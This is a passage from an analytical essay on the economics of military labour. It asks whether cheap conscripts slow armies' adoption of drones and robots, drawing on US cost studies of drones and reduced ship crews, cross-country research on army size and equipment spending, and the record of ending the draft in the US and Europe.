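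Procurement spending per service member also rose, from $37,000 in 1994 to $71,000 in 2014, after inflation. Cancian treats this as the same substitution of capital for labour that businesses make when wages rise, and points to the growing share of drones among military aircraft.

The rise looks too large for pay alone to explain. Cancian's totals imply that personnel spending per head, reservists included, grew by about 27 percent over those twenty years, while procurement per head grew by 92 percent. If the price of equipment didn't change and the Pentagon was responding only to the cost of people, the formula from the previous section would require an elasticity of about 2.7, more than twice the estimate of roughly 1.2 from historical military data. The starting year also exaggerates the trend, because the Pentagon was buying unusually little equipment in the 1990s. Cancian mentions other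 reasons for the American preference for technology, including a democracy's concern about casualties.

High personnel costs can also leave less money for machines. In the 2000s, the US Navy and Air Force cut personnel to pay for new equipment, but pay and benefits rose so quickly that they absorbed the savings. Some critics of a volunteer force had feared this, and it happened in the two services that depend most on ships and aircraft.

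### The cost of owning a drone

The purchase price of a machine is a poor guide to the cost of using it. The US Air Force plans to buy large numbers of Collaborative Combat Aircraft, autonomous drones that would fly alongside crewed fighters. In *CCA Sticker Shock*, Sharp (2025) used a survey of industry and government experts to model six scenarios for the programme's cost. Even at $9 million per aircraft, the lowest price in the study, the fleet would cost between $35 billion and $55 billion through 2045, including research, operation and support. These estimates rest on guesses about drones that the Air Force has barely begun to use, but Sharp expects the fleet to cost less over its lifetime than many crewed aircraft programmes.

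The cost of support can also determine which kind of drone an army should buy. Suppose a reusable drone needs two soldiers with a truck to fetch it after it lands, and an expendable drone doesn't. At $50,000 a year each, the soldiers cost $3 million over 30 years, even if the army is at peace and they only train. Conscripts at $5,000 a year each would cost $300,000, which makes the reusable drone look much better. In this case, cheap soldiers might change the type of drone an army buys without making it buy fewer.

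The best official comparison of a crewed and an uncrewed aircraft is CBO's *Usage Patterns and Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021). It compares the Air Force's RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, with the Navy's P-8 Poseidon, a crewed patrol aircraft. The drone was cheaper to buy, at an average of $239 million compared with $307 million, according to Acquisition Talk's *CBO compares cost of UAS and manned ISR aircraft* (2021). Its recurring costs were also lower, at about $18,700 per flying hour compared with a projected figure of about $29,900 for the P-8.

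That is a saving of 38 percent per hour. When CBO added the cost of buying the aircraft, the saving shrank to 17 percent. The RQ-4 has a shorter expected life, so the Air Force has to spread its purchase price over fewer flying hours.

Crashes are a large part of the difference in reliability. Between 1994 and 2019, the Air Force lost 23 RQ-4s per million flying hours, while the Navy lost no P-8s. At $239 million per RQ-4, those losses come to about $5,500 per flying hour, or nearly half of the $11,200 saving in recurring costs. The true figure is lower if the drones that crashed were already old, and the accident rate has fallen over time. A comparison of dollars per hour also leaves out the fact that nobody dies when an RQ-4 crashes.

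The two aircraft aren't perfect substitutes either. CBO notes that having people on board can improve the chance of success on some missions. Wyatt and colleagues report that Australia bought the MQ-4C Triton, a naval relative of the RQ-4, to supplement its P-8s, so Australia has to pay for both.

### The people behind an uncrewed patrol

To keep one uncrewed Predator or Reaper over a target around the clock, the US Air Force uses four aircraft and about 108 people on the ground, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force* (2021). About 49 of these people work at a control centre, usually in the United States, and the other 59 at an airfield near the war. If each person works a standard American year of 2,087 hours, that is about 26 hours of paid time for each hour over the target.

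A single aircraft needs so many people because it stays in the air longer than anyone can work. The control centre needs ten pilots and ten sensor operators for each patrol to cover shifts, rest and leave. The signal from the United States travels by satellite and arrives too late for a safe manual landing, so the airfield needs three more pilots and three more sensor operators for take-offs and landings. More than half of the 108 people are maintainers. The total excludes the analysts who study the video, but CSIS argues that a crewed aircraft with the same sensors would need them too.

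CSIS found that the drones' personnel costs per flying hour were considerably lower than those of crewed surveillance aircraft, mainly because the drones spent far more time in the air. But commanders used the cheaper hours to get more surveillance, adding the drones and their staff to the existing force. In 2017 the Predators and Reapers flew 385,000 hours, roughly six times as many as all of the Air Force's crewed surveillance aircraft combined. The U-2, a crewed spy plane that does much the same job as the RQ-4, kept flying 16,000 to 17,000 hours a year while the RQ-4 fleet's annual hours grew to more than 32,000.

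CSIS attributes this to an enormous unmet demand for surveillance, and suggests that drones might replace people in jobs where demand is more limited. The supply run is probably closer to that kind of job, because a battalion needs a certain tonnage each night and has little use for ten times as much. But it might send more supplies, or hold positions further forward, once deliveries became less dangerous.

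The Air Force also staffed its drone squadrons partly out of habit. It modelled them on crewed squadrons and mostly required drone pilots to be officers, as it had other pilots since 1948. The US Army, by contrast, let enlisted soldiers fly a version of the Predator that took off and landed automatically. In September 2019, 20 percent of the Air Force's drone pilot posts and 28 percent of its sensor operator posts were empty, even though training a drone pilot cost, by some estimates, 95 percent less than training a conventional one. General Atomics, which makes the Predator and the Reaper, helped to fund the study. It has a stake in the recommendation to automate more, though less obviously in the unflattering staffing figures.

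More autonomy would reduce the number of operators, but they fill only a minority of the patrol's 108 posts. Automatic take-off and landing would eliminate six posts. If each crew at the control centre could also fly four aircraft at once, the patrol would need 15 fewer people, leaving 87. Even with no pilots or sensor operators, it would still need 82 people unless the Air Force changed how it did the other jobs.

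### Small crews at sea

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in 2003 that the crew is the largest single cost over a warship's life. The US Navy had begun cutting crews in 2001 under an initiative called optimal manning. By 2009 the enlisted crews of its cruisers and destroyers were about 16 percent smaller, according to GAO.

GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017), which examined costs up to 2015, found that after the Navy cut its crews, personnel costs fell for most classes of ship, but higher maintenance costs offset the savings. Maintenance backlogs also grew. In 2010 the Navy concluded that the smaller crews had made its ships less ready, and it began to put sailors back.

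Small crews may not be the only cause. Navy officials also cited longer deployments, and GAO didn't try to separate the causes. Even fully crewed ships can deteriorate if they miss repairs, and GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2017) reports that the Navy reduced or deferred maintenance to meet the demand for ships overseas.

There is better evidence that the Navy had underestimated the work. GAO's *Right-Sizing Navy Ship Crews* (2017) reports that a Navy study found sailors working as much as 20 hours a week more than they were supposed to. The Navy had also ignored the work crews do in port, when many sailors are away on leave or training. After it revised its method, it decided that a destroyer of its main class needed 32 more people, an increase of about 10 percent, and that one class of amphibious ship needed 23 more. gCaptain's *GAO Urges U.S. Navy to Improve Ship Crewing Data Management* lists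 sending ships to sea with too few sailors among the causes of two collisions in 2017 that killed 17 people.

The Navy took the idea further with the Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship for coastal waters. GAO told the Senate that the Navy hoped to run it with a core crew of no more than 50, and to save money over the ship's life by leaving much of the maintenance to teams on shore. *The Effect of Shipboard Manning Levels on Operational Effectiveness*, a later study from the Naval Postgraduate School, modelled the daily routine of the core enlisted crew. It estimated that sailors who stood watch would work more than 14 hours a day and sleep less than six and a half. In the model, the engine technicians and electricians had the heaviest workload and slept the least.

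The Navy also set out to reduce the crew of the much larger Zumwalt destroyer. GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* found that estimates of the ship's operating and support costs were too optimistic because they relied on unproven assumptions whose risks the Navy had not analysed. By 2017 the Navy had enlarged the crews of its new ship classes as it gained experience with them, and GAO warned that the crews might have to grow again.

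The Littoral Combat Ship had many other problems. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Littoral Combat Ship/Frigate (LCS/FF) Program* (2017) mentions cost overruns, construction faults, and doubts about whether the ship was well enough armed or could survive battle damage. The ship's troubles suggest that a navy should be wary of counting the sailors it removes as a saving until it knows who will do the repairs they did, but they don't prove that small crews can't work.

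### When technicians are the bottleneck

In an army with cheap soldiers, maintenance may limit the use of machines more than their purchase price does. Suppose a ministry has already bought eight robots for the battalion. Each robot takes up half of a technician's time, so the battalion's two technicians can keep only four running. The battalion then needs 40 soldiers to move its supplies. With two more technicians, it could run all eight robots and would need only 28 soldiers.

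Suppose a battalion can get four robots at no charge, and they would free twelve soldiers but require two additional technicians. If a soldier costs $4,000 a month, the twelve are worth $48,000, so the battalion should be willing to pay up to $24,000 a month for each technician, ignoring spare parts and power. If a soldier costs $500 a month, the limit falls to $3,000. A good mechanic might well earn more than that in a civilian job, in which case the battalion would do better to leave the robots unused and use twelve more soldiers.

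An army with cheap soldiers can't justify outbidding civilian employers for technicians, which an army with expensive soldiers can afford to do. The difficulty of hiring technicians slows its adoption of robots even when an ally donates them, and a fall in the price of robots won't change this unless they also become easier to repair.

Technicians are likely to be scarce because their skills are valuable elsewhere. Ilzetzki and Reichardt (2026), in *GI Jobs*, matched US military occupations to civilian ones and found that military jobs demand more skill on average than private-sector jobs, especially in areas such as repair and equipment maintenance. They compare the knowledge needed to repair a tank with that needed to repair a car. Military jobs most resemble manufacturing jobs, so an army has to compete with factories for mechanics.

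A state with a draft can get around this by conscripting mechanics too. A Greek electrician on €50 a month is a very cheap technician for the army. That could make machines more attractive to a conscript army than the example implies, especially if they resemble civilian machines and the electrician needs little extra training. But he will leave within about a year, and he may be much more valuable in his old job. In Ilzetzki and Reichardt's model, a draft moves people out of civilian work where they would be more productive, even though the military assigns each recruit to the job that suits him best.

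Armies can also pay contractors to do the maintenance. When Australia needed surveillance drones in Afghanistan, its air force joined a Canadian lease under which a contractor supplied a set number of flying hours with the Heron drone. Wyatt and colleagues say that this let Australia start using the drone quickly and limited the training it had to do. A contractor still has to pay its technicians market wages, so leasing helps an army short of skills much more than one short of money.

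### Why a saving doesn't explain a purchase

Even if the accounts prove that a robot is cheaper than the soldiers it replaces, the army may have bought it for another reason. In 2005 and 2006, for example, Australia's army and other services were busy overseas and urgently wanted surveillance. They bought Skylark drones directly from the manufacturer and dropped an existing procurement plan in favour of the ScanEagle, which the US Marine Corps already used. Both were in service within about a year. Wyatt and colleagues attribute these decisions to operational need. An economist who knew only the drones' price and Australian soldiers' pay might have attributed them to the high pay.

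Official justifications can mislead in the same way. Cancian notes that the Navy defended the cost of its Ford-class aircraft carriers partly by pointing to their smaller crews. Reducing crew sizes may have been a real motive, or just an argument for an expensive ship the Navy wanted anyway. Causation can also run the other way, as when the Navy and Air Force cut personnel in the 2000s to free up money for equipment.

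Better cost data wouldn't show whether the cost of soldiers affects the adoption of autonomous systems. That would take a planning document in which officials changed their choice when the cost of soldiers changed, or a comparison with a similar army that faced a different cost. The American accounts provide neither, and they cover a single country in which pay, wealth, technology and the fear of casualties all rose over the same decades.

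## What comparisons across countries and decades show

Researchers who compare many countries can draw on more variation than the American accounts contain. They have mostly found that states with expensive labour spend more on equipment per soldier. But they rarely observe what a soldier costs, so they use national wealth as a stand-in, and wealth affects what an army buys in several other ways.

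### Equipment's share of the budget

In *Democracy and the Preparation for War*, the political scientist Erik Gartzke (2001) asked whether democracies spend more on equipment because their leaders fear casualties. He tried to explain the share of a country's defence spending that goes on equipment by whether the country was a democracy and how much capital, such as machinery and buildings, its economy had per worker. Wages are usually high where workers have a lot of capital, so a government there should find soldiers expensive compared with machines.

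Gartzke found that countries with more capital per worker spent a larger share of their defence budgets on equipment. Once he controlled for capital per worker, whether a country was a democracy did not help explain that share.

That counts against the view that democracies buy machines mainly to protect their voters' sons. Many democracies are rich, and their wealth may explain why they favor equipment. But a yes-or-no variable for democracy does not distinguish countries that draft soldiers from those that hire them.

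Soldiers' pay also affects the measure directly, whatever the army buys. Suppose two armies each have 1,000 soldiers and spend $10 million a year on the same equipment. The first pays its volunteers $30,000 each, so equipment takes 25 percent of its budget. The second pays its conscripts $5,000 each, so equipment takes 67 percent. The second army looks far more capital-intensive only because it pays its soldiers less. If underpaid conscripts were most common in countries with little capital per worker, this would have hidden part of the pattern Gartzke was looking for. But many rich European states also drafted men during the Cold War, so it is hard to say whether the error hid the pattern or exaggerated it.

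### Why armies grew and then shrank

Adams (2024), in *The rise and fall of armies*, reports that the share of the population serving in the military in ten European countries rose for about 900 years and then fell for 100. Adams attributes both changes to rising income. A poor country needs most of its people to grow food. As farming becomes more productive, the country can spare more of them for war. Later, the country gives up more civilian output for each soldier, so the government replaces soldiers with equipment.

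The medieval figures are rough estimates of army sizes that the sociologist Pitirim Sorokin published in 1937. They cover only wartime, and Adams scaled them to match later data. The statistical tests use better records, covering up to 146 countries between 1816 and 2007. Adams's coefficients imply that the share of people in the military peaks when income reaches roughly $5,000 per person in 1990 dollars. Since 1950, a doubling of income has been associated with an 8 percent smaller share, or 18 percent smaller in countries at war.

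A smaller army isn't necessarily better equipped, so Adams also looked at military spending per soldier divided by the country's income per head. If a country spends $60,000 per soldier and has an income of $30,000 per head, the ratio is 2. The ratio would stay at 2 if spending per soldier grew at the same rate as income, but in practice it rises slightly. When a country's income grows by 1 percent, its military spending per soldier grows by about 1.11 percent.

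### An elasticity without soldiers' wages

Adams uses this small difference to estimate the elasticity of substitution without data on soldiers' pay. The estimate relies on a version of the least-cost model in which everyone is either a soldier or a civilian worker. When a worker who produces Z becomes a soldier, the country loses Z in output. A unit of equipment always costs one unit of output, so the price of a soldier relative to equipment is Z, which rises in step with national income.

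With S soldiers, M units of equipment and an elasticity of σ, the least-cost rule becomes

M/S = k × Z^σ

where k is a constant. Dividing both sides by Z gives equipment per soldier relative to income:

(M/S)/Z = k × Z^(σ−1)

If income rises by 1 percent, this ratio therefore rises by about σ − 1 percent. In one comparison, Adams observes a rise of 0.11 percent, which implies an elasticity σ of 1.11.

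The article gives elasticities of 1.15 to 1.24, but the coefficients in its main table are 0.11 for all years and 0.18 for war years, which imply elasticities of 1.11 and 1.18. Adams also ran several tests on countries at war that allowed for the size of their opponents' economies. The table below converts the coefficients into elasticities, with 95 percent confidence intervals based on Adams's standard errors.

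| What Adams compared | Coefficient on income | Implied elasticity | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country with itself over time, all years | 0.11 | 1.11 | 1.09 to 1.13 |
| Each country with itself over time, war years | 0.18 | 1.18 | 1.03 to 1.33 |
| Countries at war, allowing for opponents' economies | 0.22 | 1.22 | 1.11 to 1.33 |
| The same, each country with itself | 0.34 | 1.34 | 1.15 to 1.53 |
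| The same, countries in the same year | 0.16 | 1.16 | 1.03 to 1.29 |

These elasticities are all above 1, but most only slightly, so equipment's share of spending should rise when soldiers become more expensive, though usually not by much. Older studies that Adams cites found similar values. DeBoer and Blackley found an elasticity above 1 but declining in American data since 1929, and Ridge and Smith found an elasticity of 1 in British data.

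Even a huge rise in the cost of soldiers might change the budget only modestly. Suppose a country spends 10 percent of its defence budget on equipment and the rest on soldiers, and soldiers then become fifty times as expensive relative to equipment. The equipment share would rise to about 15 percent with an elasticity of 1.11, about 18 percent with 1.18, and about 30 percent with 1.34, the highest in the table. The example is crude, since armies also buy fuel and buildings.

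### What the estimate assumes about the draft

Adams's model assumes that a government chooses whatever is best for its citizens, so it counts the full opportunity cost of each soldier. Adams acknowledges that this assumption isn't generally realistic. It is a particular problem for the claim about cheap soldiers, which says that a state with a draft will ignore part of that cost. Because the model excludes this distortion, its results can't show how large it is.

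The estimated elasticity also depends on this assumption. If the state went on underpaying its conscripts as the country grew richer, the cost of a soldier to the defence ministry might have risen only half as fast as national income. The same data would then imply an elasticity of about 2.2, because each percentage point of growth in the relative price would have produced twice as large a response. If the cost of a soldier rose a quarter faster than income, for example because the state replaced conscripts with volunteers, the elasticity would be about 0.9. At that elasticity, equipment's share of spending would fall as soldiers became more expensive.

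Adams points out another weakness in the spending figures. They include soldiers' pay in full for some countries, in part for others, and not at all for the rest. Suppose a country with an income of $20,000 per person spends $10,000 on each conscript's pay and $10,000 on his equipment, then ends the draft and has to pay each volunteer $30,000. If the figures include pay, spending per soldier doubles from $20,000 to $40,000, and the country appears to have replaced soldiers with equipment, even though it still spends $10,000 per soldier on equipment.

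The count of soldiers leaves out reservists and contracted support staff. An army that hands work to contractors, as the Pentagon did, spends more per soldier even if no machine has replaced anyone. Countries that keep a small standing army and store equipment for a large reserve also look more capital-intensive than they are.

### Missiles as a rival explanation

Armies may also have shrunk because of changes in technology. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, argue that railways made armies of millions possible and precision weapons later made them less useful. Before railways, a large army had to take its food from the land it marched through, and an army of millions would soon have starved. From the late twentieth century, states could hit distant targets accurately without moving a mass of soldiers towards them, and the soldiers had also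 become easier targets.

"Technology and the Era of the Mass Army" compares 443 cases of a great power at war in a given year, drawn from thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. After 1859, when France first made significant use of railways in a war, armies were on average 2 million soldiers larger, and the share of the population under arms rose by 2.1 percentage points. After 1970, around the time cruise missiles became practical, armies were about 1.2 million soldiers smaller, and the share under arms fell by 2 points.

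Many other things changed after 1859 and 1970, so Onorato and colleagues also looked directly at railways and cruise missiles. Each additional 1,000 kilometres of railway was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers. After a country acquired cruise missiles, the share of its people under arms was 1.3 percentage points lower. Once they included both technologies, the two dates no longer had a statistically significant effect on the size of armies.

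The railway result also held up in a stricter test. A government that expected a large war might have built railways to prepare for it, so the plan for a mass army would have caused the railways. To rule this out, Onorato and colleagues used the railways of nearby countries that weren't great powers, such as Belgium and Switzerland, to predict how far each great power's network would have grown anyway. Larger predicted networks still went with larger armies. Their article *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), published two years later, reaches the same broad conclusions about both technologies.

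Onorato and colleagues' evidence on missiles is weaker. They had no similar way to check whether cruise missiles caused smaller armies, and few great powers fought wars after 1970. Their estimates also vary widely. When they controlled for income, population, democracy and trends over time, cruise missiles were associated with armies about 4 million soldiers smaller, which is more than the 2.8 million in the average army of a great power at war in the twentieth century. In the versions that used neighbours' railways, the effect of missiles on the share of people under arms was no longer statistically significant. The missile variable may partly reflect other late Cold War changes, such as nuclear weapons, which gave similar results when used in its place.

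Adams has some evidence against a purely technological explanation. Among countries at war in the same year, when the same inventions existed everywhere, richer ones still spent more per soldier relative to their income (last row of the table above). But richer countries also tend to get new weapons first, so the comparison can't rule out technology. The two explanations may reinforce each other, if expensive soldiers gave rich countries a reason to develop precision weapons.

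If missiles caused most of the decline of mass armies, cheap soldiers may not prevent it. More infantry are of little use at any wage if they can't survive long enough to reach the enemy. The price of soldiers would matter mainly in jobs where a person can still do what the machine does.

### The wars an army expects

Armies also choose equipment for particular enemies. In *The Army You Have*, Sechser and Saunders (2010) studied why some armies were more mechanised than others between 1979 and 2001. They looked at the mix of soldiers and armoured vehicles such as tanks, which reflects what a commander can use on the ground more closely than a share of the budget does.

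Saunders and Sechser report in their summary of the research, *The new defense budget may change less than you think* (2014), that countries that had recently lost or drawn a war against insurgents at home had fewer vehicles per soldier than countries without such a failure, after accounting for other factors. Countries that had failed against insurgents abroad had slightly more. They suggest that a government can decide never to fight another foreign insurgency, but it can't refuse to fight one at home. For that it needs people to patrol villages, where tanks may get in the way.

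Insurgencies at home also complicate comparisons based on wealth, because they are more common in poor countries, where soldiers tend to be cheap. Some generals in these countries would want infantry to fight insurgents even if each soldier cost as much as an American one. A researcher who saw many soldiers and few tanks might mistake that preference for a response to low wages. Similarly, an army that needs people to talk to villagers has less use for an autonomous vehicle than one that needs to move shells across open ground.

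### Who pays and who dies

The burden of fielding a soldier can differ between voters and the treasury. Caverley (2014), in *Analyses of arming and war*, treats foreign policy as a form of redistribution, and the argument depends on who bears the burden of defence. A voter with a below-average income pays less than an equal share of taxes, but she or her children may face the same danger as anyone else if the army needs more people. She therefore has a reason to prefer machines, because richer taxpayers will pay more of the bill for them.

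Suppose the average income is $50,000, a voter earns $35,000, and everyone pays the same tax rate. If the government spends $100 per person on ground robots, she pays $70. If it drafts more soldiers instead, her family faces the full average risk. She might vote for the robots even if they cost the country more than the soldiers would. This incentive is stronger in unequal countries, where a typical voter's income is further below the average.

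Gartzke's finding that democracy adds nothing seems to count against this, but voters' incentives also depend on inequality and on who serves, so they might be strong in one democracy and weak in another. Caverley also built three new measures of an army's stock of capital relative to its personnel. A stock reflects what an army has available better than annual spending does, because it includes a tank bought ten years ago. Caverley used the measures mainly to study whether well-equipped democracies act more boldly abroad. If they do, they may enter wars because of the equipment they have, and those wars may change what they buy, which would make the link between cost and equipment even harder to isolate.

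Horowitz, Simpson and Stam found that conscript armies tend to suffer more casualties than volunteer armies in wars between states, which fits their argument that states are careless with soldiers they haven't had to pay for. In the supply run example, such a state would count a soldier's death as a small loss and would keep sending people until robots became much cheaper.

But differences in equipment could also explain the higher losses. If volunteer armies have more armour and artillery per soldier, they may lose fewer people even if their leaders care no more about casualties. Very large wars also push states towards conscription, so conscripts are more likely to be fighting in the deadliest wars. The result therefore shows that armies with cheap soldiers often lose many of them, but not that the low cost made their leaders turn down machines that would have saved lives.

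### When equipment changes the price of soldiers

The choice of equipment can also affect the cost of soldiers. Onorato and colleagues propose that technology determines how large an army a state wants, and that the army's size then determines how the state recruits it. They draw on the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who suggested in 1883 that a state would have to conscript a very large army, because paying so many people a market wage would require ruinous taxes.

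The history of railways supports part of this chain. Among the great powers, each additional 10,000 kilometres of track was associated with an increase of about 5 percentage points in the chance of having universal conscription, meaning a draft that the rich couldn't buy their way out of. The estimate was about 17 points when neighbours' railways were used to predict each country's network. There was no such increase for conscription in general, which several states had introduced long before trains. Railways seem to have encouraged states to extend the draft to people who had previously escaped it.

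Railways were expensive machinery, but they made each additional soldier more useful by carrying him to the front and keeping him fed there. A researcher who compared great powers in 1900 might therefore have found the most machinery in the countries with the most conscripts. A country with cheap soldiers can still invest in machinery when it makes those soldiers more effective instead of replacing them.

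Causation could run the other way, with precision weapons leading states to replace conscripts with better-paid soldiers. A state with 400,000 conscripts might buy guided missiles because a neighbour has built a strong air defence, find that it now needs only 150,000 soldiers, end the draft and start paying market wages. A researcher who later saw that the country had expensive soldiers and advanced weapons could wrongly conclude that the cost of soldiers drove it to buy the weapons. Onorato and colleagues found only limited evidence that precision weapons have led states away from conscription. Cruise missiles were associated with a statistically significant move away from it in two of their eight estimates.

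Governments also choose a draft for reasons related to the civilian economy. Lindsay Cohn and Nathan Toronto found in *Markets and Manpower* (2017) that states that intervene heavily in their labour markets are more likely to use conscription. A volunteer army has to compete with other employers for recruits, which is easier in a flexible labour market where people often change jobs. The laws and institutions that determine civilian wages and how readily firms replace workers thus also help set the price of a soldier. Strict labour laws might lead a state to draft its soldiers while its factories install robots to avoid hiring. If those factories then supplied the army too, the country could have cheap soldiers and many military robots, even if its generals were less inclined to buy robots than generals elsewhere.

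Some of the records are also poor where soldiers are cheapest. Onorato and colleagues warn that the Chinese troop numbers they use for 1949 to 2000 may be too high. Overcounting troops makes an army look larger and its spending per soldier look lower, which is the pattern the claim about cheap soldiers predicts.

### National wealth and the price of soldiers

Income per head is a reasonable guide to the opportunity cost of a soldier, but a poor guide to the budget cost where a draft keeps pay below the market wage. In the early 2000s, Denmark had a draft, while the Netherlands, which was about as rich, had suspended its own. A study that used national income to estimate the cost of soldiers would treat the two countries' soldiers as about equally expensive, although Denmark could pay some of its soldiers less. A proper test of the claim would compare countries that are equally rich, equally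 threatened and equally able to buy weapons, but where soldiers cost different amounts.

Rich countries can also afford more machines at any given wage, and they can often build their own. In Adams's comparison of opponents at war, countries with larger economies than their enemies devote a smaller share of their people to the military and a similarly smaller share of their income. Their economic advantage therefore seems to have little effect on the mix of soldiers and spending. But the comparison doesn't separate the price of soldiers from the ability to build weapons.

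The measures are also weak evidence about autonomy. A tank replaces some infantry but still puts its crew in danger, and a cruise missile may need a large organisation to find its target. Onorato and colleagues' data end in 2000, Sechser and Saunders's in 2001 and Adams's in 2007, before armies had many ground robots. National totals can't show what happened in a single job, such as mine clearing in Kuwait after the 1991 Gulf War, where people and machines could do the same work.

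Cheap drones make the problem worse. If an army spends $1 million on 2,000 small drones instead of $5 million on a tank, it spends $4 million less on equipment and has one fewer armoured vehicle. Gartzke's measure and Sechser and Saunders's measure would both show a move away from machines, even if the drones did work that used to require a company of soldiers.

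## What happened when states ended or restored the draft

When a government ends a draft, its army has to start paying recruits close to what they could earn elsewhere. If cheap soldiers discourage armies from buying machines, equipment per soldier should then rise, and it should rise more slowly or fall if the draft returns. But wars and threats often affect both the draft and the equipment budget.

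### What the Gates Commission expected

In March 1969 President Nixon set up the President's Commission on an All-Volunteer Armed Force (1970), usually called the Gates Commission after its chairman, the former defense secretary Thomas Gates. Its members included the economists Milton Friedman and Alan Greenspan. In February 1970 it recommended ending the draft. It estimated that the military paid new recruits about 60 percent of what similar men earned as civilians, and it proposed raising average basic pay in the first two years by 75 percent, from $180 to $315 a month. Including food, lodging and benefits, the monthly cost of each man would rise by 45 percent, from $301 to $437.

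The commission thought officers were keeping down the costs that appeared in their budget, and didn't consider the services "profligate or inept". It predicted that once recruits became more expensive, the services would mechanise manual tasks and choose equipment that lasted longer and needed less repair. It didn't estimate the savings, because that would have meant examining every military activity and the transition would take a long time. As a rough guide, the least-cost formula implies that if recruits cost 45 percent more and nothing else changed, equipment per recruit would eventually rise by about 56 percent with an elasticity of 1.2, and by about 20 percent with an elasticity of 0.5.

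The commission counted about 117,000 military jobs that civilians could do in a force of 2.5 million. Using civilians in those jobs would save perhaps $100 million a year. More than two-thirds of the jobs were in the Air Force, which had never drafted anyone. The Army relied most on draftees, but the commission found no enlisted jobs there to hand over, because so many soldiers served overseas and needed posts to return to. Limits on civilian staff and budgets were an obstacle as well as price. The Pentagon tried to bring in civilians four times between 1952 and 1965, and each time these limits led it to cut back, drop or reverse the effort.

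### The United States after 1973

Congress extended the draft for two years in 1971 and let it lapse in 1973. The Wilson Quarterly describes the change as a political response to middle-class anger over the draft and the Vietnam War. That makes the case a better test of whether losing drafted labor leads militaries to automate, since the generals didn't end the draft because they had already chosen machines to replace soldiers. But the services had more than three years' warning, so some may have adjusted early, and the war was ending at the same time.

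The price of soldiers may also have risen less than the Gates Commission's figures suggest. In *Defense Manpower Issues* (1975), Richard Cooper of RAND told a later government commission that manpower cost only $600 million a year more than it would have with a draft. That estimate depends on what Congress would have paid draftees if the draft had continued, and the Gates Commission had wanted to raise their pay either way.

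U.S. troop numbers fell a long way, but mostly for reasons other than the end of the draft. The United States had about 3.5 million people on active duty in 1969. In April of that year, ten months before the Gates Commission reported, the president's budget message already suggested a force of 2.0 to 2.5 million after Vietnam. According to *From Conscripts to Volunteers* (Williams 2005), the force shrank only slightly in the first years without a draft. It still numbered about 2.1 million in 1990, when the Pentagon began planning to cut it to 1.4 million because the Cold War was over.

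The United States did not shift its defence budget towards equipment in the first five years after the draft ended. According to *From Conscription to Volunteers* (Bove and Cavatorta, 2010), which covers NATO countries between 1970 and 2008, personnel's share of US defence spending rose from 31.5 percent in the last years of the draft to 39.4 percent in the five years after it. Equipment's share fell from 20.6 to 19.8 percent, and the whole budget shrank by 15 percent after inflation. In 1995 dollars, annual spending on personnel rose by about $6 billion, and annual spending on equipment fell by about $11 billion, or 18 percent. Equipment spending per soldier could have risen only if the force had shrunk by more than 18 percent.

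The withdrawal from Vietnam distorts these shares. The largest change was a fall of about $37 billion a year in a category that includes operations, maintenance and fuel, which covers much of the cost of running a war. Personnel's share would have risen when that spending fell even if recruits' pay had stayed the same. Recruits also left sooner than planners had hoped. Williams reports that the proportion who quit before the end of their first contract rose from 26 to 37 percent, so the services had to recruit and train more people.

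Researchers at RAND were still urging the Pentagon to substitute equipment for people several years later. In *The Allocation of Military Resources*, Cooper and Roll (1974) argued that capital was getting cheaper relative to labour, and recommended labour-saving equipment and replacing broken parts instead of repairing them. Cooper and Rostker (1974) considered automating supply lines in *Military Manpower in a Changing Environment*. In 1977 Cooper told Congress in *The All-Volunteer Force and Defense Manpower* that it was "imperative" to find ways to replace manpower with equipment. This suggests that the services had made little progress.

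After the draft ended, experienced people replaced inexperienced ones. Cooper estimated that a force split evenly between first-term and career soldiers could save $1 billion to $2 billion a year compared with one that was 60 percent first-term. Jehn reports that by the early 2000s more than half of the force had served for over five years, compared with about a third in the 1950s and 1960s. Longer service reduced the need for recruits even without new machines.

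In the late 1970s military pay fell behind civilian pay, and the quality of recruits dropped. By 1980 nearly half of the Army's new soldiers scored in the bottom 30 percent of young Americans on aptitude tests, compared with 28 percent in 1968. That would have made complicated equipment harder to use. Congress then raised basic pay by 14 percent in 1981 and 11 percent in 1982, as Warner and colleagues describe, just as the Reagan administration was starting a large weapons build-up. The military therefore bought more equipment as soldiers became more expensive, which fits the claim that cheap soldiers reduce demand for equipment, but worry about the Soviet Union led to both the pay raises and the build-up.

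Equipment spending was low in the years just after the draft ended and grew quickly only about eight years later. New ships or tanks could plausibly take that long, but the American record doesn't show whether the growth was a slow response to higher pay or a response to the Soviet Union. US forces had also begun to automate before recruits became expensive, when they built a barrier of electronic sensors in Vietnam during the draft.

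### Britain, France and the savings that didn't appear

Britain took in its last conscripts in 1960, while West Germany still had a draft in the early 1970s. Yet Bove and Cavatorta's figures show that the two countries divided their defence budgets almost identically in 1970–74. Equipment took 16.7 percent of the British budget and 16.5 percent of the German one, and personnel took about half of each. If expensive soldiers quickly led armies to buy more equipment, the two budgets should have looked very different by then.

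The gap opened later, and by 2004–08 equipment's share had risen to 22.9 percent in Britain and fallen to 14.2 percent in Germany, which still had its draft. Williams found that in 2002 Germany spent only a quarter as much as Britain on modernising equipment for each active-duty soldier, although their defence budgets were roughly similar. Germany had about a third more soldiers, so most of the difference came from how each country divided its budget. Williams argues that the cost of Germany's conscripts crowded out spending on equipment. But Britain also aimed to fight overseas, which requires transport and equipment that an army training at home can do without. In 2003 Britain had 22 percent of its active-duty personnel abroad, while Germany had 3 percent.

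France ended the draft later. President Jacques Chirac surprised the military by announcing the decision in 1996, and the last conscripts left in 2001. The cost of soldiers doesn't seem to have been the main reason. Most of the Western European countries that ended the draft around then barred conscripts from serving abroad, and Williams calls them virtually useless for the foreign missions that NATO had begun to emphasise. Conscripts who can't be sent abroad aren't an alternative to robots there, however little they earn. Ending the draft gave France more soldiers it could use overseas, which might have weakened the case for machines on those missions. Williams notes that by 2003 France had raised starting pay for privates and was still struggling with the transition.

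Some European leaders hoped that smaller volunteer armies would free money for new weapons. The table shows approximate changes in inflation-adjusted annual spending from the years just before each country ended its draft to the years just after. It uses Bove and Cavatorta's average budgets and shares.

| Country | Total defence spending | Personnel | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | down 15% | up 6% | down 18% |
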